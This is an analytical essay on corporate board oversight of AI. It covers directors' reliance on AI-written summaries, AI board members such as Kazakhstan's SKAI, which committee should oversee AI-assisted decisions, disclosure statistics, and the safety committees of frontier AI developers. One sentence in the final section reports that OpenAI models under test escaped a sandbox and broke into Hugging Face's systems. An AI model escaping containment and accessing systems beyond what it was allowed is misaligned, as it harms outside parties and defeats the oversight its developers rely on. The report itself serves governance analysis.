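The finance chief, Donald Romans, had told the directors that $55 was "in the range of a fair price", though at the beginning of the range. Nobody asked him why it was at the bottom, whether they could see his study, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours before Pritzker's offer expired. The court thought that if they had asked, Romans would have said that his figures were rough and that he had meant them only to test whether a debt-funded purchase was feasible.

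The five outside directors were experienced people, four of them chief executives and the fifth a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. They argued that Section 141(e) protected them, and the court accepted that even an informal account from an officer can count as a report. But a report must bear on the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had never read, and Romans's study addressed a different question. The court found the directors grossly negligent. It did not require an outside valuation, since a company's own managers are often better placed to value it.

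A court would probably not make directors pay damages on those facts today. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for a lack of care. Insurance rates for directors rose sharply afterwards, and the legislature responded by allowing the charter clause.

### An acquisition approved on an unchecked summary

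Suppose a manufacturer's board is considering buying a supplier. The deal team loads the supplier's accounts and 3,000 contracts into an AI system, which produces a twelve-page summary. The directors receive the summary five days before the meeting, read it closely and discuss it for three hours. Nobody has checked it against the contracts, and it omits a clause that lets the supplier's largest customer leave if the supplier is sold.

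This board has behaved much better than Trans Union's. It had notice, a document and time to think. But its summary could have the same defect as Romans's study: the figures could be accurate but measure the wrong thing, such as the revenue the supplier has under contract instead of the revenue that would survive the purchase. The defect is also harder to notice in a polished summary, because the errors read as well as the rest, whereas a few questions would have exposed how little Van Gorkom knew about his agreement.

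Whether Section 141(e) protects these directors depends on who presented the summary and what the directors knew about it. If the finance chief presented it as her team's work and they had no reason to doubt her, they are probably covered, and she would have to answer for it. If the cover page said that software had written it and no director asked who had checked it, their reliance starts to look blind. Checking the summary a week later would not make the original vote informed, because the Van Gorkom court judged the directors in that case by the information reasonably available when they voted. The directors here would have to reconsider the deal while they could still change it.

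The charter clause would probably protect the directors from paying damages in either case. But the company would still have overpaid for a supplier that was about to lose its main customer. The directors might have prevented that by asking who had read the largest contracts.

### Must the judgment be a person's?

Some lawyers hold that the law bars directors from delegating judgment to a machine. According to an article that South Africa's University of Fort Hare published in December 2025, described in IT-Online's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), section 76 of the country's Companies Act lets directors delegate only to a human being or an organisation with legal personality, and AI is neither. UK courts treat a director's judgment as independent if it is "his own", as Mondaq's *The Fiduciary Duty Dilemma* recounts. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026) warns that uncritical reliance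 on AI output may cast doubt on whether a UK director has exercised independent judgment and reasonable care.

The best objection to this view is that directors already adopt conclusions they could not have reached themselves. A board that accepts a bank's valuation model without understanding it exercises little more judgment than one that accepts a chatbot's answer. But directors can question the bank, and the company can sue it. That difference explains the remedy IT-Online describes, in which a human expert tests the system's output and the directors then weigh what the expert tells them. The remedy works only if the expert does the testing, which a consultant who signs forty AI-written reports a week is unlikely to do.

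Others would allow directors to use AI output directly, provided they supervise it. Goodwin tells directors to learn the tool's limitations, test what it produces and treat it as one input among several. According to *AI in the boardroom: A guide for directors* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, the judge in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case brought by Australia's securities regulator, saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board materials. He also stressed that directors' duties are personal and cannot be delegated. Matera's argument about failing monitoring systems rests on similar reasoning.

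A director with time to check an AI summary against 3,000 contracts would not need the summary. Supporters of relying on AI can answer that nobody re-audits the accounts either, and that spot checks reveal a good deal. This is reasonable, but perhaps less convincing for AI. An accountant who gets ten difficult entries right has probably got the rest right too, but a language model can handle ten difficult clauses correctly and still make up an easy one.

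Both camps let boards use AI output and differ over output that no accountable person has vouched for. In Delaware, the wording of Section 141(e) favours the stricter camp, but only on whether directors are protected. The section does not stop a director from reading unverified output, but she cannot count on its protection if she relies on that output and it turns out to be wrong.

### South Africa's King V code

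The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) is the country's main corporate governance code and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. It asks board members to exercise "independence of mind" and to answer for the consequences of their responsibilities, "even those that have been delegated". For automated technologies, it calls for human oversight and override mechanisms "commensurate with the level of risk", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025). By that measure, a tool that proposes a price for an acquisition needs far more checking than one that drafts the agenda.

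King V is a code, not a statute. Organisations that adopt it apply its principles and explain where they have changed or left out a recommended practice. Under the code, they should not treat these practices as rules. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* notes that no South African law expressly requires boards to oversee AI, although general duties do so indirectly. Parmi Natesan, who heads the institute behind the code, told JSE Magazine's *Critical point* that it was too early to judge the code's effect.

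### Should the law allow machine directors?

A few scholars go further and ask whether software should hold a board seat. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) lists much of this work, including Zhaoyi Li's "Artificial Fiduciaries", which favours letting AI serve as an independent director alongside human ones. The idea is attractive because human outside directors have little time, get most of their information from management and may be friends of the chief executive. An AI system could read every board paper the company has produced and would have no such friendships.

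The strongest argument against making software a director is that a director's duties work because she can lose something she values if she breaches them, such as her savings, her reputation or her seat. Software has none of these. Its independence is also doubtful, because someone must choose its data and write its instructions. If management does so, a machine director could be less independent than a friend of the chief executive, and its bias would be harder to see.

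Supporters of AI directors can reply that the human directors would remain answerable, and that some legal systems already let companies serve as directors. A firm that supplied the software could take the seat and pay for the software's mistakes. That would solve much of the accountability problem, but the firm would then be the director, using the software as a tool. Delaware allows neither software nor companies to serve as directors, and only its legislature could change that.

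### The AI member of Samruk-Kazyna's board

On 26 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, its wholly owned sovereign wealth fund, which holds many of the country's largest companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced a "digital independent member" with voting rights, which had analysed the board's decisions since 2008. The government's account of SKAI's first meeting, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), also states that SKAI has voting rights, but describes a modest contribution. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that they would exceed the annual plan.

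Later documents describe SKAI's status more cautiously. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it among eight members but identifies only four people as independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a section of the state railway company's draft Hong Kong listing document, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, in Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, describes it as a platform that the board uses in its work.

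SKAI's right to sit on the board is open to question. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law, like Delaware's, allows only a natural person to be a director. When minority shareholders' representatives raised the matter, the fund cited a special law under which the government elects its board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who chooses the directors but doesn't address who is eligible.

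He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, since Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions. SKAI must already have taken part in at least one written vote. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, it took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, and the board met in person only five times in all of 2025. The attendance table does not show how any member voted.

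Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in. A shareholder challenge is unlikely while the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A challenge would be more likely at a listed American company, which has thousands of shareholders and attracts lawyers looking for cases.

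International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, took a less risky approach by making an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. The system follows discussions live and offers analysis. Observers usually cannot vote, so this avoids most of the questions about SKAI while giving directors much the same information.

### Directors who put board papers into a chatbot

Many directors already use chatbots to prepare for meetings, but few companies have acknowledged this in their public governance documents. In April 2026, researchers for Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, checked the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies and found that none mentioned the use of generative AI.

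The main benefit is that directors depend less on what management chooses to emphasise. Goodwin expects AI tools to narrow the information gap between boards and executives, as do Bafus and colleagues. A director with three years of board papers in a secure system could ask for every mention of customer complaints, compare figures across quarters and arrive with questions that the latest presentation would not have prompted. Such a tool might have helped Boeing's directors before the first 737 MAX crash, but only if the warnings were in their papers.

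These tools may eventually also raise the standard expected of directors. The Van Gorkom court required directors to consider all material information "reasonably available to them". If a search that once took a week takes a minute, more information is arguably available, and a director who refuses to use the tool may have to explain why she missed something. Andrew Godwin asks in the title of a work Bell cites whether directors could have a duty to use AI.

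The most immediate risk is a breach of confidentiality. If a director pastes details of an unannounced merger into a consumer chatbot, the vendor's staff or a hacker may see them, the vendor may use them to train future models, and a court could later order the vendor to preserve the conversation. Goodwin recommends that directors avoid personal accounts and do board work only in systems the company controls, under contracts that forbid training on the company's data and set a schedule for deleting it.

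AI summaries also threaten directors' independent judgment, a risk that is less visible and that a secure system does not reduce. A director who starts with a summary considers the points it includes before she can decide for herself what matters. If all ten directors use the same tool, they may also overlook the same paragraph, and the board loses much of the value of having ten readers. Directors could guard against this by reading the papers on major decisions in full, then using the tool to look for what they missed.

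Insurance may not cover the mistakes that remain. A 2026 article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, reports that some insurers want directors' policies to exclude claims arising from AI use.

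## Which committee should oversee AI decisions?

A board that meets seven times a year cannot follow thousands of AI-assisted decisions, so many large boards give part of the job to a committee. Having two responsible committees helped SolarWinds' directors in court. The lack of any committee charter mentioning aircraft safety hurt Boeing's directors in their 2021 case. A committee charter is a short document in which the board sets out the committee's duties, and is separate from the company's founding charter. Delaware law lets boards decide which committee to use, and neither judge told them which to choose.

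Boards that name a committee to oversee AI most often name the audit committee. The accounting firm EY reviews the filings of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Its *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) found that, among the companies that disclosed a committee for AI in 2025, audit committees accounted for 44% and no other kind for more than 15%. Habit probably explains some of this, since 78% of the companies in the same review gave cybersecurity to the audit committee.

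Many directors also think of AI as a security problem. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 69% put cybersecurity, privacy or intellectual property among their top three AI worries. Only 35% chose the risk that overreliance on AI outputs weakens human judgment. But an insurer's AI system can refuse thousands of valid claims without having a security flaw.

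### What each committee sees and misses

An audit committee is used to questioning controls and asking for evidence, and it hears from internal auditors, who test whether the company follows its own procedures. But it mostly looks for harm in the accounts, where an insurer's claims system that wrongly refuses patients would at first show up as higher profit. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) adds that a committee focused on risk may neglect the strategic side of AI. An audit committee suits a company that uses AI mainly for bookkeeping, payment checks and office work, or one whose board is too small for another committee.

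Many banks and insurers also have a risk committee, which is better suited to overseeing AI decisions about customers. It can weigh the risk of a faulty lending model against the company's other risks and set limits, such as the error rate at which people must take over. But it is less likely to ask whether the company should use the system at all, and it may treat harm to customers as just one of many risks.

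Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018 (Henderson and Smith, 2026, *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*). Such a committee can track how AI systems work, what they cost and how much the company depends on one supplier. It suits companies that build software or run many AI systems. But its members may know little about insurance or hiring law, and if they pushed management to invest in AI, they may be slow to recognize that it is hurting people.

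A governance committee is well placed to decide who should oversee AI decisions, because it already looks after the board's structure and the directors' skills. But it meets fewer than five times a year on average and rarely hears from the people who run claims or lending, so it would struggle to oversee the decisions directly. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) gives the committee a similar role, covering board composition, directors' education, directors' own use of AI and what the company tells investors.

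The full board should make the largest decisions about AI. If a lender's main product is an automated credit decision, every director should help decide whether to deploy or replace the model. The full board is less suited to regular monitoring, because when all the directors share responsibility for a topic, it can easily happen that none of them reads the reports between meetings and follows up.

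PwC argues for dividing AI oversight by subject rather than leaving it to the board alone or to any single committee. For example, the audit committee would oversee model governance and AI in financial reporting, and the compensation committee would oversee AI's effects on the workforce. This lets directors who know the subject oversee each use of AI, and it suits large companies with many uses. But committees can miss problems that cross their subjects. If one supplier's model screens both job applicants and insurance claims, two committees may each see a small fault without either seeing a pattern. Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* reports a similar gap, with boards often overseeing the workforce and technology separately.

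It seems best to assign oversight of AI-assisted decisions by the harm a decision can do, not by the software behind it. For example, a wrongly refused claim should go to the committee that would handle it if a human examiner had made the mistake. The technology committee, if there is one, can advise on why the model failed.

### What Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin chose

Three large companies have made quite different choices, which Wenger compares in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* using their 2025 filings. Wenger works at Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which advises investors on how to vote their shares.

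Meta made its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee responsible for overseeing "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures". The committee also oversees the content on Meta's services and the well-being of young users, so it already deals with much of the harm Meta's AI could do.

Citigroup relies on its Technology Committee, which reviews AI trends that may affect the bank's strategy. Management informs the committee about "policies, practices and standards related to, Generative Artificial Intelligence". This wording covers tools that write text or code more clearly than it covers an older statistical model that decides who gets a credit card. The bank may well oversee such models elsewhere, but defining a committee's duties with a fashionable term can leave out the more consequential systems.

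Lockheed Martin splits AI oversight between its full board and several committees. The full board keeps "primary oversight of the Company's governance of AI and related risks", while the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, and another looks at AI in secret military programmes. The governance committee oversees a sustainability plan that includes a goal of training AI developers in ethical principles.

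Wenger rates Lockheed's disclosure as exceptional and suggests it may explain why the company faced no AI-related shareholder proposals, while Meta faced several. That is possible, but Meta would probably attract more proposals than an arms manufacturer whatever Meta's proxy statement contained, because it runs social networks that billions of people use and has faced lawsuits over its AI training data.

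*Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) shows smaller differences between companies. Visa's board oversees AI in general, and its audit and risk committee handles the risks. Penguin Solutions, a much smaller technology company, assigns oversight of the use of generative AI tools to a committee for cybersecurity and technology risk. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, describes a chain that runs from the board and its audit and risk committee through an AI governance committee and a specialist team to ordinary employees. The lower levels matter because a board committee can act only on what people below it measure and report.

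### How an insurer could assign its AI decisions

Most of these descriptions are too general to show who would learn about a particular bad decision, or when. A hypothetical health insurer illustrates how a board could be more specific.

The insurer begins by listing its AI-assisted decisions. Each department reports every system that recommends or makes a decision about people or money, including features inside software it has bought. The list should describe how each system works in practice, so a system counts as deciding alone if examiners approve its refusals within seconds. Omissions are the most serious mistake at this stage, since no committee will oversee a decision that is not on the list.

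Next, the insurer should rank the decisions by how badly a mistake could hurt someone or how much legal trouble it could cause, whichever is worse. Averaging the two would make a decision that is disastrous in one way and harmless in the other look moderate. Refusals to approve treatment rank first on both measures, because patients may go without care and the law is getting stricter. Niemann notes that in 2025 some US states enacted laws on insurers' use of AI in utilisation review, the process by which an insurer decides whether a treatment is necessary.

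Errors also add up quickly when a system makes many decisions. Suppose it refuses 2,000 requests each working day and 2% of the refusals are wrong. That makes 40 wrong refusals a day, or 2,400 in the roughly 60 working days between quarterly meetings. A quarterly report is useful for spotting trends, but it is much too slow for dealing with a serious fault.

The insurer then makes one committee and one executive responsible for each kind of decision. If two committees share a decision, each can assume that the other is watching it. The executive needs the authority to switch the system off, so the head of the business concerned is usually the right choice. A chief AI officer can explain how a model works but does not normally decide which patients get treatment. PwC recommends a single executive to lead the company's AI plan. That person can coordinate while other executives answer for particular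 decisions. Some financial regulators already require firms to name responsible executives in a similar way.

The board writes the duty into the committee's charter. One sentence could be enough: "The committee oversees the company's use of automated systems to refuse or reduce care or payment, and reviews their results at least quarterly." This wording describes the decision rather than the technology, so it will still apply when the insurer changes its software. The names of systems and executives belong in a separate schedule that the committee can update easily. Niemann found that boards are less likely to put AI duties in a charter when they assign those duties to the audit committee, perhaps because its members regard AI as part of the risks they already cover. Boeing's audit committee also covered risk in general, but it overlooked aircraft safety.

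Finally, the board settles what each executive must report, how often, and which events cannot wait for a meeting. The result might look like this:

| AI-assisted decision | Harm and legal exposure | Committee | Executive | Regular report | Report at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing treatment or payment | Severe: patients go without care; state insurance law | Risk | Chief medical officer | Quarterly: refusals, share reversed on appeal, results by patient group | A test or regulator's letter showing refusals of care that the law requires |
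| Flagging claims as possible fraud | High: honest patients and doctors wait for payment | Risk | Head of claims | Quarterly: share of flags that investigators confirm | Evidence that the system singles out a legally protected group |
| Estimating the cost of unpaid claims | High: false accounts; securities law | Audit | Chief financial officer | Quarterly: estimates compared with actual costs | An error large enough to change published accounts |
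| Screening job applicants | High: lost jobs; anti-discrimination law | Compensation | Head of human resources | Twice a year: pass rates by age, sex and race | A test showing unlawful bias, or a regulator's inquiry |
| Drafting routine letters | Low, unless a letter misstates patients' rights | Audit | Chief operating officer | Yearly: errors in a checked sample | A false statement of rights sent to many patients |

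The triggers in the last column are the hardest part to get right. If they are too broad, directors get so many alarms that they stop reading them, but if they are too narrow, 2,400 patients may lose treatment before the next meeting. Boeing's later system, which aimed to tell directors about a serious event within 24 hours, is a reasonable model for the top row.

Relying only on the executive in the fourth column to report problems is also risky, because the chief medical officer may have chosen the system and promised savings from it. The insurer could let its head of compliance or internal audit write directly to the chair of the risk committee when a trigger occurs, without the chief medical officer's approval.

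Some decisions will fit two rows. If a fraud flag leads to a refusal of treatment, the insurer should also count it as a refusal. Otherwise, it could lower its reported refusals by relabelling them. The governance committee can settle such cases. Once a year it can also check that the list is complete, that the named executives still hold their jobs and that the committees held the reviews their charters require.

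Having no triggers and no reports is riskier for directors than having precise triggers. Directors may worry that precise triggers create evidence against them, because a letter that meets the test in the top row would look very much like a red flag. But directors who respond to such a letter face little risk of liability, especially after the second Boeing ruling.

### Why the counts run from 8% to 54%

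It is hard to tell how many boards have done anything like this because published estimates differ widely. The lowest comes from *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), a report by ISS, the other large proxy adviser. In ISS's database of company disclosures as of January 2026, 245 of 3,048 US companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 share indexes, or 8%, disclosed that their board oversaw AI. Wenger looked only at the S&P 100, a group of very large companies, and found such disclosure in 54% of their 2025 proxy statements. Of the companies that disclosed oversight, 63% named a committee and 37% gave the job to the full board.

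These figures conflict less than they seem to. If all 54 of Wenger's companies are among the 245 that ISS counted, the other 191 come from a group of more than 2,900 smaller companies and make up between 6% and 7% of it. Disclosure of board oversight of AI is common among the very largest American companies and rare among the rest.

The figures also depend on what counts as oversight. Niemann reports that 48% of the Fortune 100 companies reviewed cited AI when describing how the board oversees risk, but some only mentioned it in a list of other risks. About 40% gave AI to at least one committee, up from 11% a year earlier. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) explains that the review covered 80 companies that had filed by the end of July 2025, so the 40% is about 32 companies.

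Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a committee advising the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cited a finding that only 15% of S&P 500 companies, or about 75, disclosed board oversight of AI. This is harder to reconcile with the other figures, because Wenger's 54 companies would account for most of the 75 and leave only about 21 among the other 400. The two counts probably used different years or different tests.

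Board oversight of AI seems to be more common in Europe, where *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found it at around seven in ten large companies.

All these researchers counted what companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from what their boards do. EY warned in its 2024 review of cybersecurity filings that a company may do something without disclosing it. Many companies may have internal AI policies they haven't disclosed. ISS overlooks this when it concludes, because only 9% acknowledge having a policy, that most companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum." Similarly, the jump from 11% to 40% in EY's figures could reflect new committee work or boards disclosing work they were already doing.

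A company's disclosure can also overstate how much oversight a committee provides. An investor who reads that a committee "oversees AI" cannot tell whether it spends three hours a quarter on the subject or ten minutes a year. Shareholders who sue may be able to get the committee's meeting minutes, but most investors never see them.

Disclosure rules could make the counts more complete, though they would not solve that problem. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk, but no equivalent rule exists for AI. Castro and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten Russell 1000 companies, roughly the thousand largest in the country, disclose how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk.

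### How many directors know about AI

Estimates of directors' expertise vary for some of the same reasons. Henderson and Smith found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. Counting individual directors instead gives 5%. These figures are consistent because boards average 10.7 directors, so 5% is roughly one such director for every two companies, and some boards have more than one.

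In PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the Conference Board, a business research group, reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025. Even if each of these directors sat on a different company's board, they would cover only about 29% of companies, compared with EY's 37%. The gap must come from the extra year or from a stricter definition of expertise.

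"AI expertise" is a very loose term. Niemann found that directors' AI experience ranged from developing AI software to holding a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to directors' biographies over the past year did so for people already on the board. So part of the reported growth in expertise comes from rewritten biographies, although some of those directors may well have studied AI in the meantime.

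In PwC's survey, 71% of directors said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% called specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said the same of a candidate's fit with the board's culture. This preference is partly reasonable, because a board has few seats, and a specialist who can't contribute to a debate about a merger or a new chief executive is a poor use of one. A board can also hire an adviser or train its current directors. But a board that wants people who fit in may pass over the candidate most likely to ask awkward questions about an AI model.

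### What investors ask for

Investors mostly want to know who is responsible. Wenger reports that in Glass Lewis's policy surveys, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the duty written into a committee charter or similar document. EY heard much the same from investors managing $55 trillion. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026), EY advises boards to consider explaining committees' responsibilities, management's reporting and directors' education, and notes that investors want more specific information about directors' technology skills.

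Investors and companies disagree more about outside standards. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* describes an ISS survey in which 58% of investors thought it timely for companies that work with AI to use a global risk framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. Among the other respondents, 84% thought it was too early to rely on one.

Glass Lewis leaves the choice of committee to the company. Under its 2026 voting policy, it may oppose individual directors after an AI-related incident if there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI caused material harm to shareholders, according to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026). It is stricter about environmental and social issues, where a Russell 1000 company can face opposition just for not disclosing the board's role.

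Glass Lewis's test depends on harm to shareholders. If an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses claims, thousands of policyholders may lose money before a regulator's fine or a customer lawsuit visibly harms shareholders. When shareholders have been harmed, Glass Lewis looks at which directors or committees were responsible for overseeing AI, so a company that names a committee also tells investors whom to hold accountable.

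Directors who fail to win majority support seldom lose their seats. Castro and colleagues counted 63 such nominees at US companies in 2026, only four of whom had left their boards. Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single standard policy from 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, so the effect of its policy may also become harder to predict.

On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC require companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how, if at all, the board oversees its deployment, and report any material effects of AI on their operations and customers. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

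The recommendation does not bind the SEC, and the agency's leaders received it coolly. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that investors could rely on the "current principles-based rules", according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. Crowell & Moring report that he also objected to a special disclosure rule for every "new thing" that affects a business. His concern is reasonable, because detailed rules often lead lawyers to copy standard paragraphs from one filing to the next. But the advisory committee's second request is modest. A company with no board oversight of AI could comply by saying so, and investors would no longer have to guess why its filings don't mention any.

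Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Wenger counted 29 proposals about technology in the 2025 season. Nine dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024. In proposals at Meta, shareholders asked for reports on subjects such as the use of data in AI and the role of deepfakes in child exploitation. ISS identifies data centres' energy use and costs as another common subject. None of these examples concerns automated decisions about claims, credit or jobs.

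Such proposals seldom pass. Henderson and Smith report that environmental and social proposals at S&P 500 companies won an average of 15% of the vote in 2026, compared with 33% for corporate governance proposals. When a founder holds shares with extra votes, a low total can hide discontent among other shareholders. At Meta, several AI proposals won high support from independent shareholders, but Wenger notes that the company's share structure made this hard to see in the overall result.

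Shareholder proposals are also becoming a weaker source of pressure. In November 2025, the SEC largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, so companies now decide for themselves whether to risk excluding one. About 300 proposals reached a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings on human capital, environmental and social subjects fell by more than 30%.

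### Do committees and expert directors improve decisions?

A company can satisfy most of these investors by naming a committee and describing its directors' skills. Doing so may not make its AI systems treat people any better, and that effect is much harder to study.

ISS found that, in the five industries where AI oversight is most common, companies with AI-skilled directors were more likely to have a disclosed AI policy. The comparison covers one point in time, so it cannot show that the directors caused the policies. A company that depends heavily on AI would probably want both. The link is also loose, because at least 206 of the 481 companies with an AI-skilled director had no disclosed policy. Only 275 companies in the whole sample had one. Having a policy also does not ensure correct decisions about patients' claims.

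Comparing accidents at companies with and without a committee would not be enough to show whether committees help. Boeing's board set up a safety committee after two crashes, and a door plug later blew off one of its aircraft. A simple comparison would count Boeing as a company with a safety committee and a poor safety record, even though the crashes came before the committee. Committees can also make a company look worse by finding problems. If the insurer's risk committee starts asking how many refusals patients overturn on appeal, the number of known errors will rise, even if the system is improving.

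A more convincing study would follow similar companies over several years and compare those that set up a committee with those that did not. A new law that forced some companies to set one up would make the comparison stronger, because their decision would not depend on how worried their directors already were. The researchers would need an outcome measure that the company does not control, such as the share of an insurer's refusals that outside reviewers reverse.

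Until a board has evidence of that kind, it chooses a committee mostly for practical and legal reasons. Someone has to read the reports, and Delaware judges look for signs that this happened. The work takes little time, perhaps an hour at each of four meetings a year.

The case for reserving a seat for an AI expert is less clear. An expert may notice that a supplier tested its model on the wrong patients, which the other directors would have missed. But the other directors may also stop asking questions because they assume the expert has asked them. ISS calls this the "lone expert" problem, and found only 128 companies in its five leading industries with two or more AI-skilled directors. An expert is probably most useful on a committee whose other members know the business and the law, since someone who knows what a valid claim looks like can more easily recognise a flaw in a claims model.

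## How do the boards of AI developers oversee training and release?

Unlike an insurer's risk committee, the board of a company that builds frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day) can examine each release beforehand because there are so few. But its directors have to rely on evidence the company produced about its own models.

### Why releasing a model is not an ordinary product decision

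Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that ordinary corporate governance works best when the people a company might hurt can bargain with it. It made this argument when explaining why it wanted a different structure. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that reflect the risks they run, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic thought AI's effects on the public could be unusually large, and gave national security risks and economic disruption as examples.

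Fiduciary duty only partly fills this gap. In the oversight cases, harm to outsiders mattered because it led to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company. A company cannot lose more than it has, so directors who looked only at its finances would treat a disaster that costs the world ten times the company's value as no worse than one that costs just enough to bankrupt it. Developers also plan for very large accidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

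The evidence is also harder for directors to judge than a sales forecast. OpenAI says it runs automated tests before a release to estimate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because better tools may later bring out abilities that the tests missed. It bases its final finding on a "holistic judgment" of everything it knows, which may include input from outside experts. These precautions are sensible, but a director still receives a conclusion that rests on many choices she did not see.

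Holding back a finished model is expensive because the developer has already paid to train it and earns nothing from sales in the meantime, and a competitor may release first. A planned share sale adds to the pressure to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by AI advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, noted reports that OpenAI intends to go public in 2027 or sooner.

Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A board that considered safety only when a model was ready for customers would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

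### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent board committee with four members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay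 a release until its concerns were resolved. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work extended well beyond threats to human survival to the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee then oversees their decision.

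In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained. Several concern the board's control over safety:

- On safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must leave shareholders' profits out of account.
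- The committee oversees safety in both development and deployment, and can require measures up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe meetings of the business's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The business must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

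The rule about the mission bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit at all in this one class of decision, which is stricter than the public benefit form requires. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce, because a director who privately worries about revenue can nearly always find a safety argument for the same vote.

The agreements gave the committee a contractual right of approval over the business's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count. It is therefore unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval, which would let the committee wait for more evidence, or whether the committee can only object, in which case the release goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. The agreements list halting releases as an example of what the committee may require, but are less clear about whether it can stop a training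 run.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said it had also delayed models at other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This testimony is better evidence than a committee charter because it describes decisions, though it leaves out which models were delayed and for how long.

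In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the business's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

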